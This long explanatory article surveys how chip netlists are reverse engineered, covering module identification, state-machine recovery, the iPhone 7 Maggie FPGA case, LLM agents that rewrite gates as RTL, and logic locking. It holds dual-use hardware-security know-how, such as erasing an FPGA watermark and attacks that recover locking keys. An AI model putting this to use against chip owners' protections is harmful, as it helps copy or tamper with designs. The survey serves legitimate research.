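Because this question includes "for every", answering it requires a solver for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) instead of an ordinary SAT solver, and QBF problems are generally harder. The solver both confirms the function and finds the control setting that selects it. In oc8051, this method identified an 8-bit arithmetic unit that adds, subtracts, rotates and negates, each under a different control setting.

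The analyst still has to match the block's wires to those of the reference circuit. Sixteen input wires have about 21 trillion possible orders, too many to try. Karadağ and colleagues describe several shortcuts. One gets a rough order from how many output bits each input affects, since the lowest bits of a number usually affect many and the highest bits affect few. Another is to test very simple inputs. If one input of an adder is 1 and the rest are 0, exactly one output becomes 1, and the two inputs that switch on the same output belong to the same column. Setting both to 1 produces a carry, which switches on the output of the next column. Repeating this puts all the columns in order. The analyst still needs word recovery to tell which of the two numbers each input belongs to, because swapping two bits in the same column leaves the sum unchanged.

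A successful proof is the most reliable evidence of what a block computes. A failed attempt to prove that a block is an adder is much less informative, because the block may compute something else, the analyst may have swapped two wires, or the word may be missing a bit.

### The share of gates explained

The table gives the share of gates that the tools placed in an identified module. The last two columns describe the later version of the tool set, which assigns each gate to at most one module. This rule reduced coverage by up to 8 percentage points.

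| Design | Gates | Earlier version | Later version | Modules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-chip router | 896 | 53% | 64% | 98 |
| eVoter (voting machine) | 1,360 | 51% | 45% | 78 |
| Open8 (processor) | 1,807 | 66% | 62% | 118 |
| cpu8080 (processor) | 2,258 | 59% | 61% | 181 |
| ae18 (microcontroller) | 3,466 | 70% | 65% | 171 |
| MIPS16 (processor) | 6,986 | 93% | 93% | 49 |
| oc8051 (microcontroller) | 8,164 | 70% | 76% | 350 |
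| RISC FPU | 14,291 | 85% | 73% | 497 |

MIPS16 is the best case by a wide margin. An analyst would examine 49 modules and a few hundred leftover gates instead of nearly 7,000 gates. Subramanyan and colleagues attribute the larger designs' high coverage to their many repeated bit slices, and the smaller designs' low coverage to irregular control logic.

The large system-on-chip was a harder test. The tools explained 68% of the 168,730 gates that remained after simplification. Subramanyan and colleagues knew from the datasheet that the chip had seven cores. Each core had its own reset input, so they could divide the chip by tracing which flip-flops each reset reached. They needed to divide it because the searches for counters and shift registers ran out of time on the whole chip. Coverage of the individual cores ranged from 62% for the ARM processor to 88% for the video controller. But more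 than 12,000 of the video controller's 19,422 gates belong to one structure, which reads the picture memory. Subramanyan and colleagues wrote a special search for this structure because they knew the chip had a video controller.

Explaining these gates is also only a modest step toward understanding a chip this size. The 68% consists of about 4,900 modules, and about 70% of those are either multiplexers or rows of gates that switch a word on and off. Knowing that a group of gates selects between two words is useful, but the analyst still has to find out what the words mean and what purpose the selection serves.

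### Recovering multipliers with algebra

For multipliers, which are hard for SAT solvers, Karadağ and colleagues list several methods that replace logic with algebra. If every wire is a number that is either 0 or 1, each gate becomes a polynomial:

```
NOT a    = 1 - a
a AND b  = ab
a OR b   = a + b - ab
a XOR b  = a + b - 2ab
```

A half adder, which adds two bits x and y, outputs a sum bit s = x XOR y and a carry bit k = x AND y. The carry is worth twice as much as the sum, so the output as a number is

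```
s + 2k = (x + y - 2xy) + 2xy = x + y
```

The product terms cancel, and two gates reduce to a plain addition. Now take a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers, a and b. It has four AND gates for the products of single bits, followed by two half adders:

```
z0 = a0b0
z1 = a1b0 XOR a0b1        k  = a1b0 AND a0b1
z2 = a1b1 XOR k           z3 = a1b1 AND k
```

The program starts with the value of the output word, z0 + 2·z1 + 4·z2 + 8·z3, and works backwards, replacing each wire with the polynomial of the gate that drives it. The last two terms come from a half adder, so they become 4(a1b1 + k). Then 2·z1 + 4k becomes 2(a1b0 + a0b1). What remains is

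```
a0b0 + 2·a1b0 + 2·a0b1 + 4·a1b1 = (a0 + 2·a1)(b0 + 2·b1)
```

This is the product of the two input numbers. Every function of 0s and 1s has exactly one polynomial of this kind (once the program replaces powers such as x² with x), so reaching this one proves that the circuit multiplies. Unlike a SAT solver, the program didn't need anyone to suggest multiplication first, though it did require the value of each output wire (1, 2, 4 or 8).

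The method is fast here because the products cancel at every step. If an optimiser has rearranged the half adders, the products may cancel much later, and the polynomial may grow to an unmanageable number of terms before they do. Many programs therefore look for the adders first and restore them. Karadağ and colleagues describe three ways to do this: analysing bit slices, training a neural network to spot the adders, and, in a 2025 method, using e-graphs. An e-graph stores many equivalent versions of a circuit, so a program can pick the one in which the adders are visible.

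Karadağ and colleagues criticize the evaluation of WolFEx, a 2023 program that extracts word-level arithmetic, for using only netlists made up of arithmetic. A real chip also contains blocks that do no arithmetic, which the program might misidentify or take far too long to analyze.

### GNN-RE: learning to label gates

*GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) replaced the library with a neural network trained on labelled circuits. The paper argues that checking every candidate block against a library takes too long and that a library misses variants of the components it contains. The second objection is fair for structural matching but too broad for functional matching, which can prove that two very different adders both add.

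GNN-RE treats the netlist as a graph in which each gate is a node. In the main tests, it describes each gate by 33 numbers, which include its number of inputs and outputs, whether it connects to the circuit's external inputs or outputs, and how many gates of each type lie within two steps of it. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each gate's numbers using those of its neighbours, then labels the gate as part of an adder, multiplier, subtractor, comparator or control logic. Gates with the same label form a module, so GNN-RE identifies a module's boundaries and type together. It assigns these labels without deriving the function a block computes, so it is closer to structural than to functional matching.

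GNN-RE labelled 98.82% of gates correctly on average. This is the mean of its scores on nine data sets, which range from 97.75% to 99.45%. The data sets are not independent, since two of them combine circuits from the others. One contains only single modules, so there were no boundaries to find. The broadest data set has 37 small designs that combine the five types of module in various ways. Alrahis and colleagues trained the network on 96,251 of its gates and tested it on 6,538. The average excludes a separate set of counters, shift registers and state machines, where GNN-RE mislabelled 9 of 72 gates.

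Accuracy can overstate how well a program identifies modules when one type contains most of the gates. On the broadest data set, a simpler classifier that used the same 33 numbers for each gate, but not those of its neighbours, got 81% of gates right. It scored only 47% on macro-F1, which gives each type equal weight. GNN-RE scored between 96% and 99% for every type on that set, so the network had learned to tell them apart. Its most common error was to label multiplier gates as adder gates, which is understandable because a multiplier adds partial products.

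GNN-RE also worked on designs that were not in its training set. When Alrahis and colleagues left carry-skip adders out of the training set, it still labelled 87% of the gates in one correctly. On a 16-bit multiplier from a standard benchmark collection, it labelled 89% of the gates as multiplier and the rest as adder, so a majority vote among the gate labels gave the right answer. But each test circuit contained only one module, so these tests did not require GNN-RE to find the boundaries between modules.

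Karadağ and colleagues object that the netlists were unoptimised, meaning the synthesis tool had not merged logic across module boundaries. The objection is serious because Alrahis and colleagues themselves cite such merging as a reason boundaries are hard to find. When an optimiser shares a gate between an adder and a comparator, the gate has no single correct label, and the patterns on both sides of the boundary change. An analyst therefore can't use the 98.82% to predict results on a fully optimised chip.

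Karadağ and colleagues criticized both WolFEx and WideGate, a 2025 neural network that predicts module boundaries, for using test netlists that contained only arithmetic. They also found that papers across the field use different benchmarks, private data and measures that can't be compared, so there is no sound way to rank the methods of 2025 and 2026 against GNN-RE or each other.

### Functions that nobody has described

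Matching against a library can identify only the functions someone has put in it. There are 2^64 functions of six inputs, and even if all 92,160 variants of each count as one, at least 200 trillion remain. Libraries work because designers reuse very few of these functions.

For larger modules, the analyst has to know more about the design in advance. To recognise the arithmetic unit in oc8051, Subramanyan and colleagues needed to know its operations and input width, which they got from the processor's instruction set. They consider a general search for such units hard to write because the operations differ from one design to the next. GNN-RE also depends on prior knowledge, since Alrahis and colleagues assume that the analyst has a high-level description of the chip and can use it to choose suitable training circuits. A network with five labels has to give one of them to every gate, even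 in a block that none of the labels describes.

The searches for known concepts in neural networks described earlier can likewise find a concept only if a researcher thought to look for it.

Algebra can produce a formula for a block without a library of known circuits, but the formula helps only if it is short. The polynomial for a multiplier factors into the two numbers being multiplied, whereas the polynomial for an arbitrary function of eight bits can have 256 terms and be no more informative than a list of the function's outputs.

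Some methods partly make up for gaps in the library. Subramanyan and colleagues' tools can report a group of repeated slices even when the slice matches nothing in the library. The repetition suggests that the group is a real unit, and with tens or hundreds of gates it is small enough for a person to study by simulating it. A template can also describe a family of functions. Karadağ and colleagues cite work by Leander and colleagues that finds encryption circuits by looking for the structure that block ciphers share, which works even if the particular cipher isn't in a library.

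Language models could propose descriptions that no library contains. The AI agents in LOCA, for example, rewrite groups of gates as RTL. An equivalence check can then test whether the RTL behaves the same way as the gates, but not whether it is a helpful description, since RTL that restates the netlist gate by gate would also pass.

Libraries help least with control logic. Adders do the same thing in different chips, but the logic that controls when they add is specific to each design, so there is usually no reference circuit to compare it with.

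## Recovering control logic and the purpose of a whole design

An adder and a register can keep a running total, step through memory addresses or multiply by repeated addition. An analyst who has found the adder and the register still doesn't know which of these the chip does. That depends on the control logic, which determines when the register loads, where the adder's inputs come from and when the calculation stops.

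Control logic is usually a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. A few flip-flops store the current state. At each clock tick, gates compute the next state from the current state and the machine's inputs. Other gates turn the state into signals that control the datapath.

### A machine with three states

Suppose a circuit multiplies x by n by adding x to a register, called total, n times. While idle, it clears total and loads n into a counter. When the signal `start` becomes 1, the circuit begins to run, adding x to total and lowering the counter by 1 at each tick. The signal `last` is 1 during the final addition, after which the circuit is done and waits for `start` to return to 0.

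The synthesis tool encodes the states idle, run and done as 00, 01 and 10. In the netlist they become two flip-flops, s1 and s0, whose next values are n1 and n0:

```
n1 = (s0 AND last) OR (s1 AND start)
n0 = (NOT s1 AND NOT s0 AND start) OR (s0 AND NOT last)
```

Once the analyst knows that s1 and s0 hold the state, a program can recover the machine's state graph, which shows every state and the inputs that lead from one to another. The program begins at the reset state, 00, which it can usually read from the flip-flops' reset wiring. It tries all four combinations of `start` and `last`, notes which states follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The table gives the next state in each case:

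| Current state (s1 s0) | start 0, last 0 | start 0, last 1 | start 1, last 0 | start 1, last 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 00 | 00 | 10 | 10 |

This takes 12 calculations, and state 11 never appears. In general, a machine with |S| reachable states and i input wires needs |S| × 2^i calculations, so each extra input wire doubles that number. The graph doesn't name the states, but the analyst can infer that 01 means "run" because s0 switches on the additions.

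### Finding the state flip-flops

The hard part is picking s1 and s0 out of thousands of flip-flops. Brunner, Lee and colleagues point out in *Hardware Honeypot* (2023) that only rules of thumb exist for this step, although there are exact methods for the later ones.

The oldest rule for identifying state flip-flops is to check for feedback. A machine's next state depends on its current state, so a path should lead from a state flip-flop's output back to its own input. Both s1 and s0 pass this test, but so does every bit of the counter and the total, since each depends on its own previous value. According to *ReIGNN* (2021), which presents a neural network trained for the task, later researchers therefore discarded candidates that did not affect a control signal, such as a multiplexer's select wire or a register's enable.

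Fyrbiak, Wallat and colleagues (2018), in *On the Difficulty of FSM-based Hardware Obfuscation*, combined five tests:

1. Group flip-flops that share clock, enable and reset signals.
2. Keep those in a strongly connected component, which is a set of gates and flip-flops where a path leads from every member to every other.
3. Keep those with a feedback path that runs only through gates, so that the flip-flop can affect its own value at the very next tick.
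4. Score how many flip-flops in the group influence and depend on one another. A score of 1 means that all of them do.
5. Score how strongly the group's outputs steer logic outside the loop, again from 0 to 1.

They tried this on two cryptographic circuits and a serial port, after enlarging a state machine in each with extra states to test anti-copying schemes. These are some of the candidates their program proposed:

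| Design | Flip-flops | Mutual influence | Control | What it was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES | 32 | 0.63 | 0.97 | Shift register |
| AES | 8 | 0.63 | 0.52 | State machine (6 of the 8) |
| SHA-3 | 128 | 0.02 | 0.80 | Datapath |
| SHA-3 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.41 | State machine |
| Serial port | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | State machine |
| Serial port | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Counter |

The scores narrow the search a great deal, but they don't identify the right candidate on their own. In both cryptographic circuits, the wrong candidate had the higher control score. The serial port's counter scored almost the same as the SHA-3 state machine, which makes sense because a counter is a very simple state machine. Fyrbiak and colleagues rejected the AES shift register partly because each of its flip-flops fed only four gates, too few to control a complex datapath.

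Enumerating the states was then practical for the small machines. On a laptop, it took about 2 seconds for the serial port (2^14 calculations), 5 minutes for AES (2^22) and 27 minutes for SHA-3 (2^25). The program could never have finished the 128-bit SHA-3 candidate, which had 2,573 inputs. Some newer programs use a SAT solver to find transitions without trying every input. *Improving FSM State Enumeration Performance for Hardware Security with RECUT and REFSM-SAT* (Geist, Meade and colleagues, 2023) is about speeding up this step.

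Another approach looks for flip-flops whose input logic resembles no other's, since these probably belong to the control logic. This reverses the similarity cue used in word recovery. Meade, Jin and colleagues built a program called RELIC on this idea (*Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*, 2016). For an 8051 microcontroller, it narrowed 578 flip-flops to 63, which included all the real state flip-flops. It did worse on a small serial port, where it flagged about a third of the flip-flops although only a tenth were state flip-flops.

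Designers can exploit both cues. Brunner and colleagues copied each state bit several times, so that the copies resembled one another, or redesigned the machine so that one state bit no longer fed back to itself through gates alone. They also added a decoy state machine with all the features the programs search for. The two identification methods they tested then either selected the decoy over the real machine or missed part of the real one.

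### When the loop swallows the datapath

In the multiplier, the state determines when the counter counts, and the counter produces `last`, which determines the next state. The counter is therefore in the same strongly connected component as s1 and s0. *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019) oversimplifies when it describes state machines as mathematically equivalent to such components.

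Suppose the designer adds a rule that the machine stops if the total exceeds some limit. The total, which the state controls, would then also affect the state, so a single comparison can bring a 32-bit register into the loop. With an 8-bit counter, the component has 42 flip-flops and up to 2^42 states, about 4 trillion. The numbers x and n also become inputs to the supposed state machine, which makes enumerating its states hopeless.

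An analyst can sometimes separate circuits that were merged into one candidate. In the serial port, one candidate of 16 flip-flops contained a two-bit state machine, a clock divider and a countdown counter. Fyrbiak and colleagues could separate the two state bits because all 16 flip-flops depended on them. But Karadağ and colleagues report that in real designs, such as a chip from a phone, feedback often joins control logic and datapath into one large component.

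### Maggie, the chip in the iPhone 7

The iPhone 7, released in September 2016, contains a small FPGA that Apple's firmware calls Maggie. People speculated publicly about its purpose, and a *Forbes* headline that year suggested that it could be key to Apple's AI plans. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) set out to recover the algorithm on the FPGA. They had already concluded from leaked circuit-board drawings, the phone's firmware and Apple's patents that Maggie controlled the Taptic Engine, the part that makes the phone vibrate, but they did not know how.

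The netlist was comparatively easy to get because Apple ships the configuration file unencrypted with the iPhone's firmware, and an open-source project had already documented most of the file format. Klix and colleagues extended that documentation and wrote a converter, which produced a netlist of 5,046 elements, including 1,342 flip-flops, 3,241 lookup tables (small tables that an FPGA uses in place of gates), 18 memory blocks and 4 multiply-and-add units. Thirty-six wires lacked a source or a destination, and the team repaired them by hand once they understood the surrounding circuit.

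Next, they simplified the netlist by splitting complex lookup tables into simpler gates and removing duplicates, which left 5,496 gates. They then looked for words and modules. Their programs assigned 3,251 of the gates, or 59%, to registers, multiplexers and arithmetic. They grouped 688 more into datapath modules by hand and identified 631 as control logic, which brought the share of gates identified to 83%. They also worked out the communication interfaces by hand.

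The feedback rule failed almost completely. Of the netlist's 55 strongly connected components, 48 had three gates or fewer and one had more than 5,000. The team instead looked for flip-flops that fed select and enable wires, then inspected their neighbours. Even when working by hand, they often could not tell where one state machine ended and the next began.

So they switched to observing the control logic in a working phone, rather than trying to work out everything it could do. They built a small circuit board that sat between Maggie and the iPhone's main board, recorded the signals entering and leaving the chip, and fed the recorded inputs into a simulation of the netlist. The simulation gave them the value of every internal wire at every clock tick. They call this method virtual probing.

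The simulation showed that the four multiply-and-add units did nearly all the calculation, each repeating a sequence of operations under the control of a state machine. To turn these sequences into equations, the team started at a unit's inputs and worked backwards:

- At a multiplexer, they looked up the select signal in the simulation and followed the input that it had chosen.
- At a register, they found the tick at which it had last loaded a value and continued from there.
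- At a memory, a communication interface or another multiply-and-add unit, they stopped and wrote down a symbol for the value.

The control signals thus had concrete values from the recording, while the data remained symbolic. The team put the equations into a Python script and checked that its outputs matched those recorded from the chip.

This avoids the explosion of states, but the equations cover only what happened during the recording. In the multiplier above, a recording with n = 3 would yield total = x + x + x, and one with n = 5 a sum of five x's. The variable n appears in neither formula because it affects the total only through the control logic. The loss matters less for a circuit that repeats nearly the same sequence, as Maggie's units did. Recordings of a neural network's activations on a set of test inputs have a similar limitation.

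Klix and colleagues gave the script to a signal-processing expert, since none of the reverse engineers had the background to interpret it. The expert found that Maggie was a motion controller. It uses two feedback signals from the vibrating actuator to estimate the actuator's position and velocity, compares these estimates with the desired movement and adjusts the drive signal to reduce the error. Among other things, this lets the iPhone 7's home button, which doesn't move, feel as if it clicks. The team also recovered the exact filter coefficients and control settings, but withheld them to protect Apple's design.

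The netlist analysis took months, largely because the team had to build its own tools. The team later automated the backward tracing and repeated that part on Maggie in days instead of weeks. The automated version still needs recorded or simulated control signals, and a person still has to simplify and interpret the equations.

Klix and colleagues say that separating the control logic is the one challenge they left unsolved. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* describes a newer method that doesn't need this separation. Each AI agent treats the registers outside its own group of flip-flops as inputs. The largest design recovered this way, part of an Intel 80386 processor, had 20,794 gates.

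### What a circuit computes and why

Karadağ and colleagues treat recovering an algorithm and understanding it as separate steps, and call the second step sensemaking. The only work on sensemaking they found was manual analysis by experts, and they cite Maggie as the example.

The two steps need different evidence. An analyst can test a recovered algorithm by running it and comparing its outputs with the chip's, but the algorithm's purpose depends partly on things outside the chip. The example circuit multiplies x by n if x stays fixed, but if x carries a new sensor reading at each tick, the same gates add up n readings, perhaps to calculate an average. A perfect description of the circuit fits both uses, so the analyst has to find out what the x wires connect to.

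For the same reason, *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents, gives no credit for returning a correct copy of the netlist. The agents must produce something that requires using the design, such as a software driver for an undocumented device.

Maggie's broad purpose was known from documents, and the expert explained its parts. Some of those explanations remain tentative. Klix and colleagues say that one stage "appears to" be a particular kind of position estimator, and that they believe another converts sensor measurements into a position. The script matches the recorded outputs, which confirms the arithmetic in those stages but not these interpretations.

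To check their approach against a known answer, they repeated it on an open-source Hilbert transformer, a circuit that shifts the phase of a signal by 90 degrees. The design had 1,044 gates, and analysing it took a few days. They gave the recovered equations, again as Python code, to an expert who didn't know what the circuit was. The expert identified it correctly and drew a block diagram that largely matched the official one. This is good evidence that a specialist can recognise a standard function from recovered equations, though the design was small and of a well-known type. It doesn't show that the expert could have worked out which product the circuit was for.

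One difference between the diagrams was an addition of zero that appeared only in the official version. The synthesis tool had probably deleted it, since adding zero changes nothing. The designer may have had a reason for including it, but no trace of that reason remained in the gates.

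## How much of the work is automated

Programs can do many of the steps described so far, at least on clean test files, but an analyst still decides which program to run, checks the output and works out what it means. Karadağ and colleagues, whose literature search ended in December 2025, concluded that nobody had published a way to automate the whole process of getting from a netlist to an understanding of the design. Since then, AI systems have automated a large part of that process, from gates to readable RTL, for small circuits.

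### The 2026 review

Karadağ and colleagues found 571 papers in databases, added 402 by following citations, and kept 187. Of those, 87 deal with extracting a netlist from a chip, 23 with FPGAs and 77 with analysing netlists. The team then tried to obtain and run any programs, images or data released with the papers. Two research assistants spent at least six hours on each set before giving up on it.

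| Stage | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| In the review | 187 |
| Released programs, images or data (30 separate sets) | 31 |
| Had available material, working programs and results to test | 18 |
| Key results reproduced | 7 |

Seven of the 187 papers (4%) passed the team's tests, but most of the others had released nothing to test. Of the 18 papers that could be tested, 39% passed, and the failures came mainly from missing test files, data or scoring programs. The 4% therefore reflects how little the field shares and is poor evidence of how many results are wrong. This lack of sharing matters for automation because an analyst who wants to connect published methods can download very few of them. All 20 available programs eventually ran, but 14 needed repairs to their setup first.

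The review left out research on hardware Trojans and obfuscation, on the grounds that such papers usually deal with one particular Trojan or scheme. Its figures therefore don't cover work on finding Trojans or breaking logic locks.

### Why the steps don't join up

Existing programs are hard to combine into a pipeline because they can require different inputs and often can't read one another's results. A word-finding program that uses the distance between cells needs a layout, which a bare netlist file doesn't include. A program that starts from an FPGA's adder blocks doesn't work on an ordinary chip.

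Many of these methods also have settings that a person must choose, such as the similarity thresholds used in word recovery. An analyst working on an unknown chip has no score for comparing different settings.

Some programs that identify modules assume that an earlier step has divided the netlist perfectly, or that the analyst already knows which wire carries which bit. Errors in earlier steps can therefore compound. If four steps in a row each handled 90% of a chip's blocks correctly, and their errors were independent, only about 66% of the blocks would be correct after all four.

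Research has also focused on the early steps of dividing the netlist and identifying modules, but tasks such as finding a vulnerability usually require an analyst to understand how the datapath and control logic work together.

It isn't clear what a complete program should produce. *A survey of algorithmic methods in IC reverse engineering* (2021) points out that the problem has no formal definition and changes with each researcher's objective. Someone checking a supplier's design for a backdoor has to examine much more of the chip than someone looking for the register that holds a secret key. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, a scoring system for attacks that involve reverse engineering, describe netlist analysis as exploratory, with no fixed order of steps.

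### Law, secrecy and missing benchmarks

Licences and non-disclosure agreements also stop researchers from publishing netlists and chip images, which is one reason the field has so few shared benchmarks. European export rules could class open-source tools for reading chips as dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civil and military uses, and researchers would then need approval to export them. Among papers with defence funding or affiliations, 10% released programs or data, compared with 7% of those with industry affiliations and 19% of the rest. Chip reverse engineering also lacks the hobbyists that software reverse engineering has, and it has no tool as widely adopted as Ghidra, a free, government-backed program for analysing software.

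Karadağ and colleagues believe that these barriers hold the field back more than the technical ones do. They may be right, but their counts show only that researchers seldom share their work, which doesn't establish how much further the field would have got if they had. More sharing wouldn't help a program determine whether a designer wrote one instruction register or three, or separate control logic from a datapath that feeds back into it.

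The distinction between technical obstacles and secrecy matters when using the history of chip analysis to predict how hard another system will be to understand. The technical obstacles may recur in a system with a similar structure. Slow progress caused by secrecy isn't evidence that the problem itself is hard, and people studying a more open system could move much faster.

### HAL and the work left to people

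Wallat and colleagues released HAL in 2019 because chip analysts had no public equivalent of the large tools for analyzing software, only loose collections of scripts. HAL stores a netlist as a graph. An analyst can browse the graph on screen, group gates into modules, run Python commands on it and save a snapshot before trying something risky. HAL can also change the netlist and write out the new version.

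Algorithms that need more speed go into plugins. Plugins also let an analyst under a non-disclosure agreement keep project-specific code private while the core of HAL stays public.

In one demonstration, Wallat and colleagues used a program to remove a watermark from an FPGA design from start to finish. An FPGA lookup table with four inputs has 16 entries. If a design uses only three of the inputs and fixes the fourth at 0, the chip can never read eight of those entries, and one watermarking scheme hides the owner's mark there. The team used HAL to find every lookup table with a fixed input and erase any unreachable entries that were not 0. This was easy to automate because there is an exact test for a suspicious entry, whereas nobody has one for whether a group of gates is, say, a position estimator.

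HAL has some users, but Karadağ and colleagues found that most of the field hasn't adopted it. A few hobbyists have also tried it. For example, CloudLabs UFSCar's *WolvCTF 2025 — LockDown* (2025) describes a security-contest player using it on the netlist of an adder that works only with the right 48-bit password.

Karadağ and colleagues expect that experts would still have to interpret and check the intermediate results even with a complete set of compatible tools. They want tools designed for that work and more research on how analysts do it.

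### Language models that write RTL

LOCA, the system of AI agents that rewrites groups of gates as RTL, runs without an analyst. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* reports tests of it with three commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol. Because a gate-by-gate copy of the netlist would pass an equivalence check, LOCA's developers also measured compression:

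```
R = 1 - (Boolean operators in the answer / Boolean operators in the netlist)
```

Boolean operators here are AND, OR, XOR and NOT. A copy of the netlist scores 0, while an answer that replaces a chain of XOR and AND gates with `counter + 1` scores much higher. A run counted as a success if a formal tool proved the RTL equivalent to the netlist and R was above 60%.

LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 of 21 combinations of model and design. Giving the model the whole netlist in one prompt succeeded on 6 of the 21. Some of these prompts were reconstructed from Gate-Breaker, an earlier system that works this way. The table shows the results for Haiku, the low-cost model, on seven designs of 43 to 882 gates.

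| Method | Successes |
| --- | --- |
| Whole netlist, standard prompt | 1 of 91 |
| Whole netlist, Gate-Breaker prompt | 1 of 75 |
| Whole netlist, agent with LOCA's checker and a similar budget | 3 of 21 |
| LOCA | 62 of 70 |

The third row is the most useful comparison because that agent, like LOCA's, could check its answers and try again. Most of LOCA's lead must therefore come from how it divides the netlist. Smaller pieces alone were not enough, since no run succeeded when the developers cut up two designs with general-purpose graph algorithms and had Sonnet rewrite the pieces. Those algorithms can split the logic that sets a register's next value, which LOCA keeps together by grouping flip-flops.

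The seven designs make LOCA look slightly better than it is, because the table includes only designs that at least one method solved. On another circuit, b10, which has 111 gates, Haiku failed all ten LOCA runs, while GPT-6.1-sol succeeded in all three of its runs. The two stronger models often solved designs without dividing the netlist. On five designs of 520 to 656 gates that the developers had held back from their earlier work, Sonnet succeeded this way in 36 of 50 attempts and GPT in 34 of 50. With LOCA, they succeeded in 13 and 14 of 15 runs, respectively.

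A model can also succeed by remembering a public design. Sonnet recovered the design of a public serial controller from its whole netlist in four of five attempts. When the developers changed the controller's behaviour in four places, Sonnet returned gate-level copies in all five attempts. LOCA with Haiku recovered the changed version in all three runs, which is good evidence that LOCA doesn't depend on memory.

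A typical LOCA run with Haiku cost less than a dollar. A run with GPT on the largest design, part of an Intel 80386 processor, cost about $25.

The developers tested whether the recovered RTL was easier to understand by asking Haiku 19 questions about the behaviour of one 105-gate circuit, using 42 equivalent descriptions of it. Haiku answered 44% of the questions correctly from descriptions with R below 20%, and 82% to 87% from those with R of 40% or more. It answered 79% correctly from the designer's own RTL. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only one small circuit, used a language model as the reader, and didn't ask what the circuit was for.

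In *RTLREX*, the language model chooses which analysis programs to run, reads their output and revises its proposed RTL. A separate check establishes whether the RTL matches the circuit for every input. RTLREX recovered equivalent RTL for all 30 benchmarks from a 2022 chip-design contest, more than WolFEx did.

These systems automate much of the manual work between gates and RTL, but they still need a clean netlist. LOCA's test designs had a single clock, known reset values and gates whose functions were known. If the netlist contained an imaging error, LOCA could reproduce the error in its RTL and still prove that the RTL matched the netlist.

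### Jane Street's chip puzzle

Jane Street published its chip puzzle on 5 August 2026 and accepted answers until 4 September. Contestants had to recover a netlist from the layout, work out what the circuit did and find an input that switched on an output named `success`. Jane Street gave them sample inputs and outputs, a worked example of an adder, and a hint that the circuit's physical arrangement gave clues to its function. The layout file also identified the type of each cell, so they didn't have to work out the gates from transistors.

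The chip checks solutions to Star Battle, a logic puzzle in which the player places stars on an 11-by-11 grid so that every row, column and marked region contains two stars and no stars touch. Some contestants worked out what the chip did block by block. Others translated the gates into formulas and had a solver find an input that turned on `success`, without needing to know that the chip checked a puzzle.

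This shortcut is older than AI agents. Hackaday's *Pull passwords out of silicon* (2017) describes how an enthusiast called q3k solved a similar puzzle. He found 320 flip-flops in a chain, which suggested a 40-character password. He then traced the gates back from the "unlocked" pin, converted them to logic and gave the result to Z3, a widely used solver, which found the password.

The contest is weak evidence about what AI agents can do. Jane Street asked people not to feed the puzzle files directly to AI tools, though they could use AI to write scripts. One person reported online that OpenAI's Codex had turned the circuit into a Z3 problem and kept working until it found the answer. In another reported success, the agent had started from someone else's published reconstruction of the chip, according to its notes. Given what LOCA and RTLREX can do, a current agent might well be able to solve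 the puzzle unaided, but these anecdotes don't establish that.

### The size of the solved designs

The larger the design, the less anyone has recovered from it automatically.

| Design | Size | What came out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial bus controller (LOCA) | 4,909 gates | Proven RTL, in 1 of 4 runs |
| Part of an Intel 80386 (earlier version of LOCA) | 20,794 gates | Proven RTL, in 1 of 2 runs |
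| System-on-chip (Subramanyan and colleagues) | 375,090 gates and similar elements | Modules covering 68% of the gates left after simplification |

Hobbyists can now make chips larger than the largest circuit LOCA succeeded on. Jane Street's *Protocol emulator ASIC competition* allows entrants about 32,000 cells on roughly one square millimetre of silicon. Commercial chips have anywhere from hundreds of thousands to billions of transistors. A simple gate takes four transistors, so a billion transistors would make 250 million gates, about 12,000 times as many as in the 80386 part. Much of a commercial chip is repetitive memory, which reduces the difference in difficulty, but by far less than a factor of 12,000.

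One limit on automation is that LOCA must prove that the assembled RTL matches the whole netlist on every clock tick after a reset, in addition to its quick, separate checks of each group of gates. Most of the designs tested had a few thousand gates or fewer, and the two final proofs together usually took about two seconds and at most 251. An analyst could divide a larger chip into blocks and give LOCA one at a time, but someone would still have to find the boundaries, and proofs about each block wouldn't show how the blocks work together.

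## Logic locking and the attacks that recover its keys

Some companies try to make a chip's netlist useless to anyone who obtains it. The best-known method is logic locking, which adds inputs for a secret key to a circuit so that it works correctly only with the right key. The company sends the locked design to a factory, gets back chips that malfunction without the key, and loads the key into protected memory on each chip before selling it. The main aim is to stop the factory from making and selling extra chips. Some designers also hope to keep people who read the netlist from copying the design.

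Researchers usually assume that the attacker has the locked netlist and a working chip, perhaps bought in a shop. The attacker can't read the key from the chip's memory, but can apply inputs and see the outputs. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) calls this the oracle-guided model, and contrasts it with an oracle-less model in which the attacker has only the netlist. In both models the attacker can tell key inputs from ordinary ones, because the key inputs are connected to the protected memory.

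Many papers call logic locking "logic encryption" or "logic obfuscation". Engels, Hoffmann and Paar object to both names in *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking* (2022). Encryption makes data unreadable, and obfuscation changes a circuit's structure but keeps its function, whereas locking restricts access to the function.

A camouflaged gate looks the same whether it computes, say, NAND or NOR, so someone who photographs the chip can't tell which it is. Unlike a locked chip, a camouflaged chip needs no key, and the factory knows each gate's function. But an attack that finds keys can also identify camouflaged gates, because key bits can stand for the possible functions of each ambiguous gate, as Zhou, Jiang and Kong point out in *CycSAT*.

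### EPIC and a lock with two key bits

Roy and colleagues introduced logic locking in *EPIC* (2008). Their method inserts XOR and XNOR gates at random places in the circuit and connects one input of each to a key bit. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the opposite. Without further changes, an attacker could read the key from the gate types, because every XOR would need a 0 and every XNOR a 1. Designers therefore run synthesis again to obscure the link between gate type and key bit.

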